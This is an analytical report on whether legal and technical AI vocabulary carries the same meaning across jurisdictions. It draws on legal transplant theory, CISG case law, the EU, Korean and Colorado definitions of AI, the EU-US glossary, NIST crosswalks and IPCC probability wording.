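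A treaty can let one language prevail in some parts and not in others. In several peace treaties after the First World War, the French text prevailed except in the parts on the League of Nations and the International Labour Organisation. An AI agreement could give priority to English in the annex on test methods, which laboratories would probably read in English anyway, and leave the texts on legal duties equal. But even a single English text would have to specify whether "robustness" includes resistance to attacks.

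The preamble deserves as much care as the definitions. A's word for "robust" might normally exclude attacks, while B's normally includes them. If the preamble lists protecting patients as the agreement's purpose, a tribunal has a good reason to include attacks, and B can refuse the skin program. If it lists only cheaper trade, A has the better argument.

Governments cannot use a preamble to specify how strong an attack the program must survive, but they could leave this to a joint committee of officials and technical experts, as existing recognition agreements do with many details. The committee could update the list of tests without a new treaty, and its decisions could help settle what the treaty's words mean. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's interpretation. The committee's minutes would therefore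 need to show that both governments had agreed to a meaning, not just that their experts had discussed it. If every decision needed both governments' consent, either could block it, so the agreement would still need a way to resolve disputes.

That procedure would have to be much faster than the three cases, since even *LaGrand* took more than two years. A small panel of experts could have 30 days to examine the raw results and decide whether a test met the agreed method. Questions about the treaty's meaning, which take longer, could go to arbitrators. The agreement should also specify whether a certificate remains valid while it is disputed, and use "must" for any interim order.

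A dispute procedure can also stop working. In September 2020, the United States appealed in a later case about Canadian lumber, but nobody could hear the appeal because WTO members hadn't agreed on how to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *US appeals panel report regarding US duties on Canadian softwood lumber* (2020). An AI agreement could reduce this risk by naming someone to appoint the arbitrators if one government refuses to.

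A non-binding statement doesn't require its translations to be reconciled, and institutes can sign one in weeks and change it when their tests improve, so it is a sensible way to run joint experiments or exchange error counts. But it leaves open whether "should" creates a duty, which translation prevails, and what happens to a product when two institutes disagree. It also can't replace the formal agreement that Article 39 of the AI Act requires before a laboratory in Seoul can certify products for the EU market.

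## What happens when a legal term is copied into another legal system?

Countries often share a legal term without any agreement between them, because lawmakers in one country copied the other's statute. Lawyers call this a legal transplant. No shared governing text or joint committee settles what the copied term means, so courts in the two countries can interpret it separately indefinitely. Legal scholars have disagreed since the 1970s about how much of the original meaning survives.

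### Do the words travel without the meaning?

In *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, the legal historian Alan Watson (1993) argues that most legal change comes from borrowing, and that a society's laws don't usually grow out of that society. In one example, rules about married couples' property passed from the Visigoths to the rest of Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. If laws depended closely on the society around them, a rule for Visigoths would hardly have suited Californians. Watson also discusses ancient laws on oxen that gore people, Roman law in Scotland and English law in New Zealand. He thought it would be fairly easy to write one basic code of private law for the whole Western world.

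Legrand argues in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, first published in English in 1997, that legal transplants are impossible. In his view, a rule consists of words and the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them. That meaning depends on the lawyers' education, language and habits of thought, much of which they never notice. A country that copies a rule gets only the words, and its own lawyers give them a new meaning.

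The two men disagree less than this suggests. Watson accepted in 1974 that a transplanted rule may work differently in its new legal system, as Bakardjieva Engelbrekt points out in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*. He was mainly interested in whether the rule existed there, while a regulator asked to accept a foreign evaluation cares mainly about how the rule works. The regulator would still have to check that, even if Watson were right about the history.

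In 1926, Turkey adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's. The legal scholar Graziadei reports that most of the population resisted the change to secular law, and that official and unofficial law still exist side by side. Someone who compared only the two codes would miss this.

### "Good faith" comes to Britain

Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, rejects the metaphor of a legal transplant because it suggests that the receiving system must either accept or reject the imported term. He argues that the term disturbs the law around it, and that both change as a result.

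His example is an EU directive on unfair consumer contracts, which Britain implemented in 1994. Under the directive, a contract term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. English judges disliked the idea of good faith. Two years earlier, in *Walford v Miles*, they had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

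In Germany the same idea, *Treu und Glauben*, had been a major influence on contract law for most of the century. Courts used it to add duties to a contract, such as a duty to share information, and to stop people from abusing their contractual rights. They even used it to rewrite contracts after drastic changes in circumstances. Judges and professors then organised these uses into an elaborate system.

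Teubner predicted that good faith would develop differently in Britain than in Germany. It would become a limit on abuses by the stronger party, which judges would work out one type of situation at a time. He gave two reasons. First, British judges reason from the facts of each case and distrust general principles. Second, German companies tend to have long relationships with their banks, workers and suppliers, and the courts there used good faith to deal with the risks of so much trust. British companies compete more and plan over shorter periods, so a general duty to cooperate would mean little to them.

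Later rulings fit this theory fairly well. In 2001 the House of Lords interpreted the directive's good faith requirement as fair and open dealing, without hidden traps for the consumer. In 2013 the High Court found a duty of honesty in a distribution contract, but derived it from the circumstances of that contract. But two rulings can't prove the theory, and English judges might have been just as cautious with a vague term from English law.

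Teubner doesn't expect every import to cause this much trouble. Rules with only a loose connection to life outside the courts move fairly easily. Others are tightly connected to how people do business, practise medicine or run a workplace, so they can't work as before unless those practices change too. He uses this difference to explain why so many transfers between Western countries went quickly and smoothly, which he says Legrand's theory doesn't explain.

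Standards are an example of a tight connection. According to Teubner, German courts often rely on terms that industry associations have negotiated, while British courts are more suspicious of them. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), a seed company had limited its liability to farmers, and the court counted the whole trade's use of similar terms against the company. A developer's argument that it had followed the industry's usual AI test might therefore be more persuasive in Germany than in Britain.

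### Does it matter how a country adopts a law?

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tried to measure what happens to imported law. They divided 49 countries into ten "origins", which developed their legal systems mostly by themselves, and 39 "transplants", which received theirs from abroad, mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They counted a transplant as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. They classed the other 28 transplants as unreceptive.

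Japan was receptive. It introduced Western law gradually, studied French and German models, and left room for local custom in its final code. Colombia was unreceptive because it copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It made a few changes, apparently without understanding how they would affect business.

The researchers then combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995 into a score for how well each country's legal institutions worked. The ratings covered the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. Countries with unreceptive adoption scored 0.70 standard deviations lower, after allowing for legal family and for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. (A standard deviation measures how widely the countries' scores vary.) Countries with French law scored 0.48 standard deviations lower. With different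 ratings from 1997 and 1998, the gaps were 0.87 and 0.35, so the manner of adoption mattered more than the choice of legal family in both sets of data.

Countries with poor institutions also had lower incomes. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785, instead of $1,400, if it had adopted its law receptively. That estimate is somewhat doubtful, because it holds only if the difference in adoption caused the difference in income.

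There are good reasons to doubt this:

- The data can't easily separate unreceptive adoption from the other disadvantages of poorer countries. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that bad institutions may have kept countries out of the OECD, in which case membership is partly a result of what they were studying.
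- Settler colonies such as Australia count as receptive because the settlers already knew English law. But they also brought money, skills and trade connections, and they took power from the indigenous population by force.
- Someone has to decide which countries were receptive. The researchers changed several doubtful classifications, including those of Mexico, Spain and the United States, and the main result survived. This helps with the doubtful cases but not with a bias in the definition itself.
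- One label has to describe a country's whole legal system. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt makes this objection to an earlier group of studies, which linked economic success to English, French or German legal origins. Labour law and company law may arrive from different places and meet different resistance. Berkowitz and colleagues used the same 49 countries and legal families as one of those studies, so much of the objection applies to them too.
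- Borrowing didn't stop after the first codes arrived. Spamann (2009), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, finds that law still spreads from core countries to others within the same legal family. An adoption in the 1850s is therefore a rough guide to the law that people were rating in the 1980s.

Graziadei adds that the quality of economic indicators is a persistent problem in such research, and that it is hard to tell whether law shapes society or the reverse. But he thinks how a country transfers a law matters more to the law's success than what kind of law it is. The historical examples support this better than the regression does.

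### One sales law in many courts

The UN convention on international sales of goods, known as the CISG, is a fairer test of the theories, because many countries apply the same rules to similar disputes. More than 90 countries have joined since it was adopted in 1980. Article 7 requires courts to consider the convention's international character and "the need to promote uniformity in its application". It mentions good faith only as something else to consider when interpreting the convention. *Good faith, the common law and the CISG* describes this as a compromise between civil lawyers, who are comfortable with general clauses, and common lawyers, who think such clauses make the law less certain.

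Critics accuse national courts of a "homeward trend", meaning they read the convention as if it were their own law. In 2004, for example, a federal court in Illinois had to decide whether a frozen port excused a seller for not delivering used rails. It looked for guidance in rulings on an American statute, the Uniform Commercial Code.

One contested term is "reasonable time". Under Article 39, a buyer who discovers a defect must tell the seller within a reasonable time or lose the right to complain. In a 1995 case about mussels, Germany's Federal Court of Justice acknowledged that legal traditions differ and suggested about a month as a generous average. In 1998 Austria's Supreme Court allowed about 14 days for inspecting the goods and complaining, unless there were special circumstances. If a hospital received a faulty scanner on 1 March and complained on 21 March, the complaint would probably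 be in time in Germany but too late in Austria.

Germany and Austria had almost the same domestic rule, which required merchants to complain promptly. The homeward trend may therefore explain why both courts chose short periods, but not why one period was twice as long as the other.

Courts in two countries also agreed on a point from the mussels case. The mussels contained more cadmium than German health guidance recommended, and the buyer argued that they were unfit for sale. The German court held that a seller doesn't normally have to meet the safety rules of the buyer's country. There are exceptions, such as when the seller's country has the same rules or the buyer has pointed them out. In 1999 a federal court in Louisiana relied on this ruling in a dispute over Italian mammography machines that didn't meet American safety rules. It upheld an award to the buyer because the arbitrators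 had found that an exception applied.

This is hard to reconcile with Legrand's strongest claim, since an American judge adopted both the words and a German interpretation of them, including its exceptions. A defender of Legrand could reply that the two judges still understood the rule differently in ways the outcome doesn't show. That may be true, but an exporter of medical equipment would care much more about the outcome.

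### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's high-risk list. It includes healthcare, medical devices, energy, drinking water, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of school pupils. To qualify, a system must also be able to significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights, or put them at risk. Companies have to check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation.

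Canada's AI bill, which lapsed in January 2025, also used "high-impact", so it is too simple to call this a copy of the EU AI Act with one word changed. Borrowed laws often have confusing origins. Graziadei gives the example of the "Torrens" system of land registration, named after an Irish emigrant to South Australia, although a German immigrant drafted it on the model of the Hanseatic cities.

The similar lists support Watson, at least on the choice of subjects, but the duties attached to them differ. The EU requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, though the provider often does it alone. Under the Korean Act, companies only have to make an effort to have high-impact systems verified or certified beforehand. Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, less than €20,000, while the EU's can reach millions of euros. A Korean company could therefore comply with Korean law and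 have no certificate for a European regulator to recognise.

Teubner would look at what each category is connected to. The EU attached its list to a system of product safety law, with notified bodies and market surveillance. South Korea put its list in a law that also promotes the AI industry, and made one ministry responsible for both regulation and promotion. That could lead the ministry to read "significantly affect" narrowly. If it decided that a hiring program isn't high-impact when a recruiter makes the final decision, the bank's program would fall outside the category in Seoul but remain high-risk in Paris.

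This is still a prediction, because the EU's high-risk duties haven't started and there are no verdicts on the same system to compare.

### Twenty countries, similar subjects

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They study twenty "middle powers", including the EU, that matter in AI policy but host no developer of the most advanced models. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and proposals that apply to general-purpose AI, as of 30 July 2026, and looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

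Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of these four subjects, and eleven cover all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and the definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least effect. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies have the power to act on what they find.

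Schwab and colleagues summarise this as agreement on the form of rules but not on their force. A country could have rules on AI evaluation that don't require a foreign developer to do anything.

The study also supports Teubner's point that new rules become attached to existing arrangements. About four in five of the institutions involved had their powers before general-purpose AI became a concern, and incident reports go through channels that other laws created. A bank might have to report an AI failure to its financial regulator, as it would any computer failure, while the company that trained the model does not report it to anyone.

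A simpler explanation for the lack of binding duties is that these governments have little power over companies in California or Beijing. They may understand "evaluation" exactly as the EU does but not think they can demand one. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it records what the texts require, not who copied whom or how assessors apply the requirements. It also covers only general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on hiring tools.

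Companies might spread a rule even where governments don't. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on whether this will happen with the EU's AI rules. On one view, the rules won't spread as the EU's data protection rules did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so developers would apply them everywhere. If both are partly right, foreign users could get a safer model without the test report that shows it is safer.

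### What the theories predict for an imported standard

Suppose South Korea adopts an accurate translation of the European standard on human oversight once the standard is finished. Korean assessors then use it to evaluate the bank's hiring program.

| | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Korea can adopt the text easily, whatever the differences between the two societies | Korea has to redesign the standard before anyone can use it |
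| Legrand | Korean assessors give the main terms a Korean meaning, however good the translation | Assessors in Seoul and Paris agree on hard cases as often as two assessors in Paris do |
| Teubner | Technical clauses carry over, but clauses about people change the workplace and acquire a new meaning | Verdicts on overseers are as similar as verdicts on log files |
| Berkowitz and colleagues | The standard works if Korea adapts it or already knows the approach, and otherwise exists mainly on paper | Countries that copy the standard blindly use it just as well |

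Watson's prediction is probably correct, but it is little help in predicting verdicts, since he accepted that a copied rule might work differently in its new legal system. Legrand's prediction is the most pessimistic and would apply even to a clause on how many seconds the stop function may take. The mammography case suggests that his prediction is too broad.

Teubner's account is the most useful to a regulator because it separates clauses that transfer easily from those that don't. A Korean laboratory can check the log format and press the stop button much as a French one would. The clause that gives recruiters the authority to overrule the program is harder to transfer. If junior staff at the bank rarely contradict a decision their manager has approved, an assessor may accept a written policy as proof of authority, or the bank may create a senior post just to sign the overrides. Certificates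 from Seoul and Paris would then describe different kinds of oversight under the same clause number.

The weakness of this approach is that people may discover a tight connection only after adopting the rule. For example, a log format might seem purely technical until a trade union notices that the logs record how fast each recruiter works.

Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously advise countries that import law to borrow from a country with a similar legal heritage or to invest heavily in information and training first. Before an AI standard took effect, Korean assessors could work through real European files and record where they disagreed with the original verdicts. Korea could then adapt the clauses that caused the disagreements, or at least tell the French authorities which ones they were.

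## Have shared AI definitions and glossaries changed practice?

Korean assessors could test an imported standard by working through real European files, and a shared glossary needs the same kind of test. Suppose two regulators each decide which of the same 100 pieces of software need an AI evaluation, and their decisions match on 70. They then adopt a common glossary and, a year later, judge the same 100 again without seeing their old answers. This time their decisions match on 82.

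The glossary may not have caused all 12 additional agreements. Two regulators that never adopted it might have gone from agreeing on 70 cases to agreeing on 79 in the same year because of a new court ruling, which would leave about 3 cases attributable to the glossary. Some agreement also happens by chance. If two regulators each picked 90% of the software for evaluation at random, they would still agree on about 82% of it (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

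Governments and standards bodies have written a lot of shared AI vocabulary since 2019. None of the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, the EU-US terminology list, or the tables that match NIST's framework to Japan's guidelines compares verdicts in this way, but they show who copied which words and sometimes how differently people interpret them.

### One definition, five wordings

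The most widely copied definition of AI comes from the OECD, which wrote it in 2019 for a non-binding recommendation and revised it in November 2023. The OECD (2024) says the definition is meant to establish what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". Lawmakers have since used it to decide who has legal duties, and most changed it slightly.

| Text | Objectives | Lists "content" as an output | Autonomy | Adapting after release |
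|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | No | Systems have varying levels | Not mentioned |
| US federal law, 2020 | Human-defined | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Systems vary | Systems vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Part of the definition | Possible but not required |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

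The OECD's 2023 text mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, as something that differs between systems. The AI Act moved it into the definition, and *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require some autonomy. This probably changes few decisions about which systems count as AI, because the European Commission considers a program autonomous enough if it produces a recommendation by itself after someone types in the data.

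The difference between the 2019 and 2023 wordings could matter more. The older one lists predictions, recommendations and decisions, which doesn't describe a chatbot's poem well. Nathan Walker, in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook edited by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, thinks one can still argue that the American law covers generative AI, but he wants Congress to update it. The United States helped write the international definition but still doesn't use a single definition at home. Walker points out that a 2022 federal law and a 2025 White House memorandum refer to a still older one, from a 2018 defence law.

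### Is a logistic regression AI?

A logistic regression is a simple formula that turns facts about a case into a probability. Suppose the employer's hiring program is one. From past applications, it has learned to calculate

*z* = −2 + 0.3 × (years of experience) + 1 × (driving licence)

where the licence counts as 1 or 0. The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). An applicant with five years of experience and a licence has a *z* of 0.5 and a score of about 62%. The program learned its numbers from data, as machine learning systems do, but a recruiter could work out the score on a pocket calculator.

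The Commission's guidelines, which it approved in draft in February 2025 and adopted that July, seem to exclude the program. They put systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression" outside the definition, on the grounds that such models can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing". Long use of a method is one sign of this.

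A careful reader could still reach the opposite answer. The sentence may cover only software that makes regression run faster, not a regression that scores job applicants. The guidelines also count a spam filter as AI if it learned from emails that people had labelled, and engineers can build such a filter with logistic regression. On 7 February, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Commission had not made the definition clear.

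Colorado's law points the other way. Rumman Chowdhury, in the same handbook, reads its definition as covering anything that infers outputs affecting users, whether the method is "rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". Hiring is also one of the decisions that the law treats as high-risk. On these readings, the program needs an assessment in Denver and might need none in Paris, although both laws took their definition from the OECD. (By March 2026 Colorado had postponed its law, so this is a difference between readings and not between actual verdicts.)

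A better definition of "infer" wouldn't remove the difference. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises, and a premise can be a model or raw data. Logistic regression fits that definition. The Commission says its understanding of inference doesn't contradict ISO's and accepts that regression models can infer, but it excludes them by adding a threshold that is in neither the ISO definition nor the OECD's.

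The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, also writing in the handbook, objects that the OECD definition covers ordinary weather forecasting, because physics equations turn sensor readings into predictions that affect when farmers plant. The Commission says the AI Act's version of the definition excludes physics-based forecasting, even when machine learning estimates how clouds behave. Both think such forecasts shouldn't count as AI, but they disagree about whether the wording covers them.

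Mitchell also complains that the definition excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can't be said to infer. The Commission agrees that a chess program may fall outside the definition if it uses minimax, which looks several moves ahead and assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply. But its guidelines also list search methods among the techniques that qualify software as AI, and minimax is a search method.

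The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission has promised to update them based on practical experience. Mitchell knows of nobody in industry who uses the OECD definition, though that is one researcher's impression, and Walker reports wide industry support for definitions of this kind. Both could be right, since a company can support a definition in a public consultation and then not use it.

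### The EU-US list

The EU and the United States tried to agree on many AI terms through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for their officials. The project began with the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), which proposed shared definitions of terms such as risk, harm, robustness and safety. The roadmap argued that a common vocabulary "in turn promotes interoperable measurements and evaluations of AI risks", but it offers no evidence for this claim. It also acknowledges that an accuracy figure can't show whether a system is fit for use without information about where people will use it, and a glossary can't supply that information.

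The first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2023, with 65 terms. The experts chose terms that were essential to a risk-based approach and whose definition would help the two sides cooperate. For each term, they looked for existing European and American definitions, then picked one, merged them or wrote their own.

They also set aside 41 "pending" terms that lawmakers or other institutions were still defining, including "risk", "harm", "conformity", "provider" and "artificial intelligence" itself. This sensibly avoided interfering with the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it, but it left out many of the words that determine legal duties. The list also has no entry for transparency or human oversight, though it defines "opacity" and describes it as usually the antonym of transparency.

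For "robustness", the European side brought a definition with a technical and a social part, and the American side brought one from an ISO/IEC specification, which defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". The experts combined the two, but the result doesn't specify whether those circumstances include attacks. A separate entry on "resilience" does include deliberate attacks, so an assessor could now file the skin program's failed attack test under robustness, resilience or security.

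The European proposal for "safety" was about accidents in machine learning, while the American one came from the same ISO/IEC specification. The experts adopted the American definition, under which an AI system should not, in defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants could be safe in this sense, though the AI Act would treat the unfairness as a risk to fundamental rights. The list covers discrimination under another heading.

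The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a second edition of its AI glossary in 2024, after receiving 34 contributions from outside experts. It amended 24 terms and added 13. The council discarded comments about pending terms but later moved four of those terms into the list: AI system, training data, deep fake and the life cycle of an AI system. The four did not include "risk", "harm" or "conformity".

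Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". The evidence is weak because people who didn't comment on the definition of "scalability", for example, may have agreed with it or may not have cared about it. Even if people agreed with a definition, two laboratories might still apply it differently.

One amendment made the list less useful to testers. The first edition explained accuracy informally as the share of predictions a model gets right, and added that the right measure depends on the task. The second edition cut both remarks and kept a more abstract definition, the closeness of estimates to the true values. The remark about measures was worth keeping, because the skin program could score 92.5% for accuracy or 58% for precision.

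The list borrowed from existing definitions more clearly than it influenced later laws. The first edition copied "profiling" from EU data protection law, and the second took "AI system" from the OECD and "deep fake" from the AI Act. The list has no legal force, so it couldn't require later laws to use its terms. The experts called the first edition preliminary and said that it didn't aim at "complete harmonisation or total alignment between the two legal systems".

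The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain a term that the second edition of the EU-US list defines, but they cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum and ISO/IEC 22989 rather than the list. One omission doesn't prove that nobody uses the list, but neither edition gives an example of an assessor, a court or a company that changed a decision because of it.

### What the crosswalks match

A crosswalk, unlike a glossary, matches two vocabularies without changing either. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page lists about a dozen, which link NIST's framework to standards and guidelines from Japan, Singapore, South Korea, ISO and others. To be listed, a crosswalk must reflect NIST's framework accurately, cover a free document and not advertise anything. NIST doesn't require anyone to apply both frameworks to the same system first. NIST also says that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean it endorses the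 other document, or that either document fully covers the other.

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. The first NIST item in a table published by NIST (2023) requires an organisation to have effective and transparent policies for managing AI risks. The table matches this item to numbered AI Verify items under nine headings, including transparency, robustness and human oversight. A company that had completed one of the robustness items would therefore have covered a small part of one row. The row contains no scores or pass marks, so the company couldn't use it to determine whether a result that satisfied Singapore would satisfy an American customer.

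The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), goes further and announces that the two countries achieved "interoperability" by completing the crosswalk. This treats the finished document as the result, but a company wondering whether it could skip a test would need to see an evaluation that both sides had accepted.

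South Korea's table is more detailed. *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2024), from the Korean telecoms standards body TTA, links each of 67 items in a Korean guidebook to the relevant parts of NIST's framework. This could save a Korean developer days of reading, but the developer would still have to find out what evidence an assessor would want for each item.

Japan and NIST compared the definitions themselves, in Japan AISI's *Crosswalk 1* (2024), a document from Japan's AI safety institute.

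| Term | NIST's framework | Japan's business guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values | The AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements" |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances | The same, and avoiding badly wrong decisions about unrelated events |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Not harming the lives, bodies or property of stakeholders |
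| Transparency | How much information is available to people who interact with the system | Giving stakeholders appropriate information, and making the system verifiable where necessary and possible |
| Explainability | A representation of how the system works | No definition |

NIST's entry for accuracy describes something to measure, while the Japanese entry includes a judgment about whether the measurement is good enough. Under NIST's definition, the skin program's accuracy is 92.5% whatever anyone requires. Under the Japanese definition, the program is accurate if the requirement is 90% and inaccurate if it is 95%. If a report from Tokyo called the program "accurate", it would mean that the program had met a requirement, and an American reader might not notice.

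Japan's guidelines also don't define validation, interpretability or privacy, and don't clearly mention resilience. They do include principles on education, innovation and fair competition, which NIST's framework doesn't define. An American evaluation file would probably not cover those subjects.

Japan AISI's *Crosswalk 2* (2024), published five months later, compares concepts instead of definitions. It lists "No differences noted" for 33 of its 39 topics, including safety, human oversight and risk tolerance. According to a footnote, this means nobody identified a major conceptual difference, though differences may still exist. That caution is justified, because two documents can discuss the same concept without agreeing on what would satisfy it. Explainability and privacy are among the 33, although the first crosswalk had found that Japan's guidelines define neither.

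The other six topics are more useful to an evaluator. For example, both documents warn about attacks, but NIST's also recommends red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Both mention drift, a gradual change in a system's performance, and NIST's adds regular monitoring to detect it. A US regulator who received a Japanese evaluation file would therefore know to ask whether anyone had red teamed the system and who was monitoring it after release.

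### What glossaries do well

The best argument for shared vocabulary is that it saves work. Linking every pair of ten frameworks directly would take 45 crosswalks, but nine would be enough if one of the ten were NIST's and each of the others had a crosswalk to it. A company could then compare Singapore's framework with Japan's by using their crosswalks to NIST's.

The saving comes with more mistakes. If each crosswalk matched 90% of items correctly and the errors were independent, matching through two of them would be correct about 81% of the time. That is accurate enough for finding the relevant pages of a foreign standard, but it is a poor basis for skipping a safety test.

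Crosswalks also go out of date. INCITS, an American standards body, replaced an early table based on a draft of ISO/IEC 23894 with its *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has a newer English text of the business guidelines. It mentions a law that took full effect in September 2025, a year after the second Japanese crosswalk. NIST's planned deletions would mean checking the crosswalks again.

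Writing definitions side by side also exposes disagreements while they are still easy to fix. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which deals with generative AI, notes in brackets that NIST's "risk" covers benefits as well as harms. That remark could stop a tester in Singapore from misreading an American risk register. The blanks in the Japanese table and the 41 pending terms in the EU-US list are useful for the same reason, as long as readers don't mistake a missing entry for agreement.

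Later documents also build on existing glossaries. The EU-US list took several definitions from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, including those of supervised learning and model training. According to INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* (2024), NIST's framework and two later ISO/IEC standards were developed independently but share some foundations with ISO/IEC 22989. Committees that start from the same vocabulary can spend their meetings on harder questions, such as which attacks to test.

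They may also delay answers to those questions. NIST's framework and the EU-US list both use the ISO/IEC wording on performance in "a variety of circumstances", and Japan's guidelines come very close to it. The three definitions of robustness are therefore almost identical, but a laboratory still could not tell from them which disturbances to test.

Assessors' judgments may have converged somewhat without anyone recording it. Two assessors who use the same glossary every day could gradually start to judge cases alike, and neither a list of definitions nor a crosswalk would show it. Legal transplants can work similarly when courts borrow each other's interpretations along with the words. Regulators would need to publish verdicts on comparable cases before anyone could tell whether this has happened with AI assessments.

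NIST and Japan's institute could start with a crosswalk that contains cases. Each could judge the same 20 test reports and publish its verdicts and reasons next to the definitions it relied on. The logistic regression for hiring and the skin program would be good candidates. If both institutes put the skin program's accuracy at 92.5% but only one passed it, they would know to discuss the pass mark rather than the definition of accuracy.

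## Do people given the same definition apply it the same way?

Researchers have tested shared vocabularies on accountants and readers of climate reports, and since 2024 government AI institutes have graded the same AI models together. These experiments provide better evidence than any glossary about whether people who share a definition reach the same conclusion.

### Probability words with official meanings

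The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, expresses probabilities in set phrases defined in a table. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "very likely" means a chance above 90%. The IPCC instructs its authors to use the table and prints it in every report so readers can look up the phrases.

The psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues tested whether the public understands these phrases, and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design. The team collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one saying that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they estimated the probability and gave the lowest and highest figures the authors could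 have meant. One group, assigned at random, saw the sentences as they appear in the reports, along with the table. The other group always saw the range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people across the 24 countries read the phrases as the IPCC does, and printing the numbers raised this to 40%. The numbers also made people's interpretations more similar across languages, which is encouraging for anyone writing an international standard.

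But even when people could see the range, most gave an answer that didn't fit it. Some may have misunderstood the range, and others may not have believed the forecast. One of the researchers said that people let their opinions affect their perceptions. A trained assessor who thinks a pass mark is too strict can still apply it, so the climate figures probably overstate the problem for AI evaluators.

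Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. He and other colleagues derived new ranges from what Americans said they meant by the phrases, then compared these with Australian and British readings of the IPCC sentences. About 40% of the readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of this gain may simply come from using wider ranges. Budescu considers the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow, and a wider range includes more answers even if nobody understands the phrase any better.

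Verma, Howgego and Padma quote two IPCC authors who disagreed about whether to act on the study. One wanted the panel to consider it carefully. The other saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the current wording. The lack of serious objections, like the silence about 24 terms in the EU-US glossary, is weak evidence of a shared understanding, because people who misread "very likely" as 70% have no reason to object to the wording.

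Agreement can also vary by country. *Lost in translation?* found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person.

### Accountants and the word "probable"

Accountants are a better comparison for AI assessors, because they apply written standards for a living. International accounting standards use many words for uncertainty and leave much of their interpretation to the accountant's professional judgement. Suppose a standard requires a company to record the cost of a lawsuit if it will "probably" lose. If one accountant takes that to mean a chance of at least 55% and another at least 70%, only the first will record the cost of a lawsuit that the company has a 60% chance of losing.

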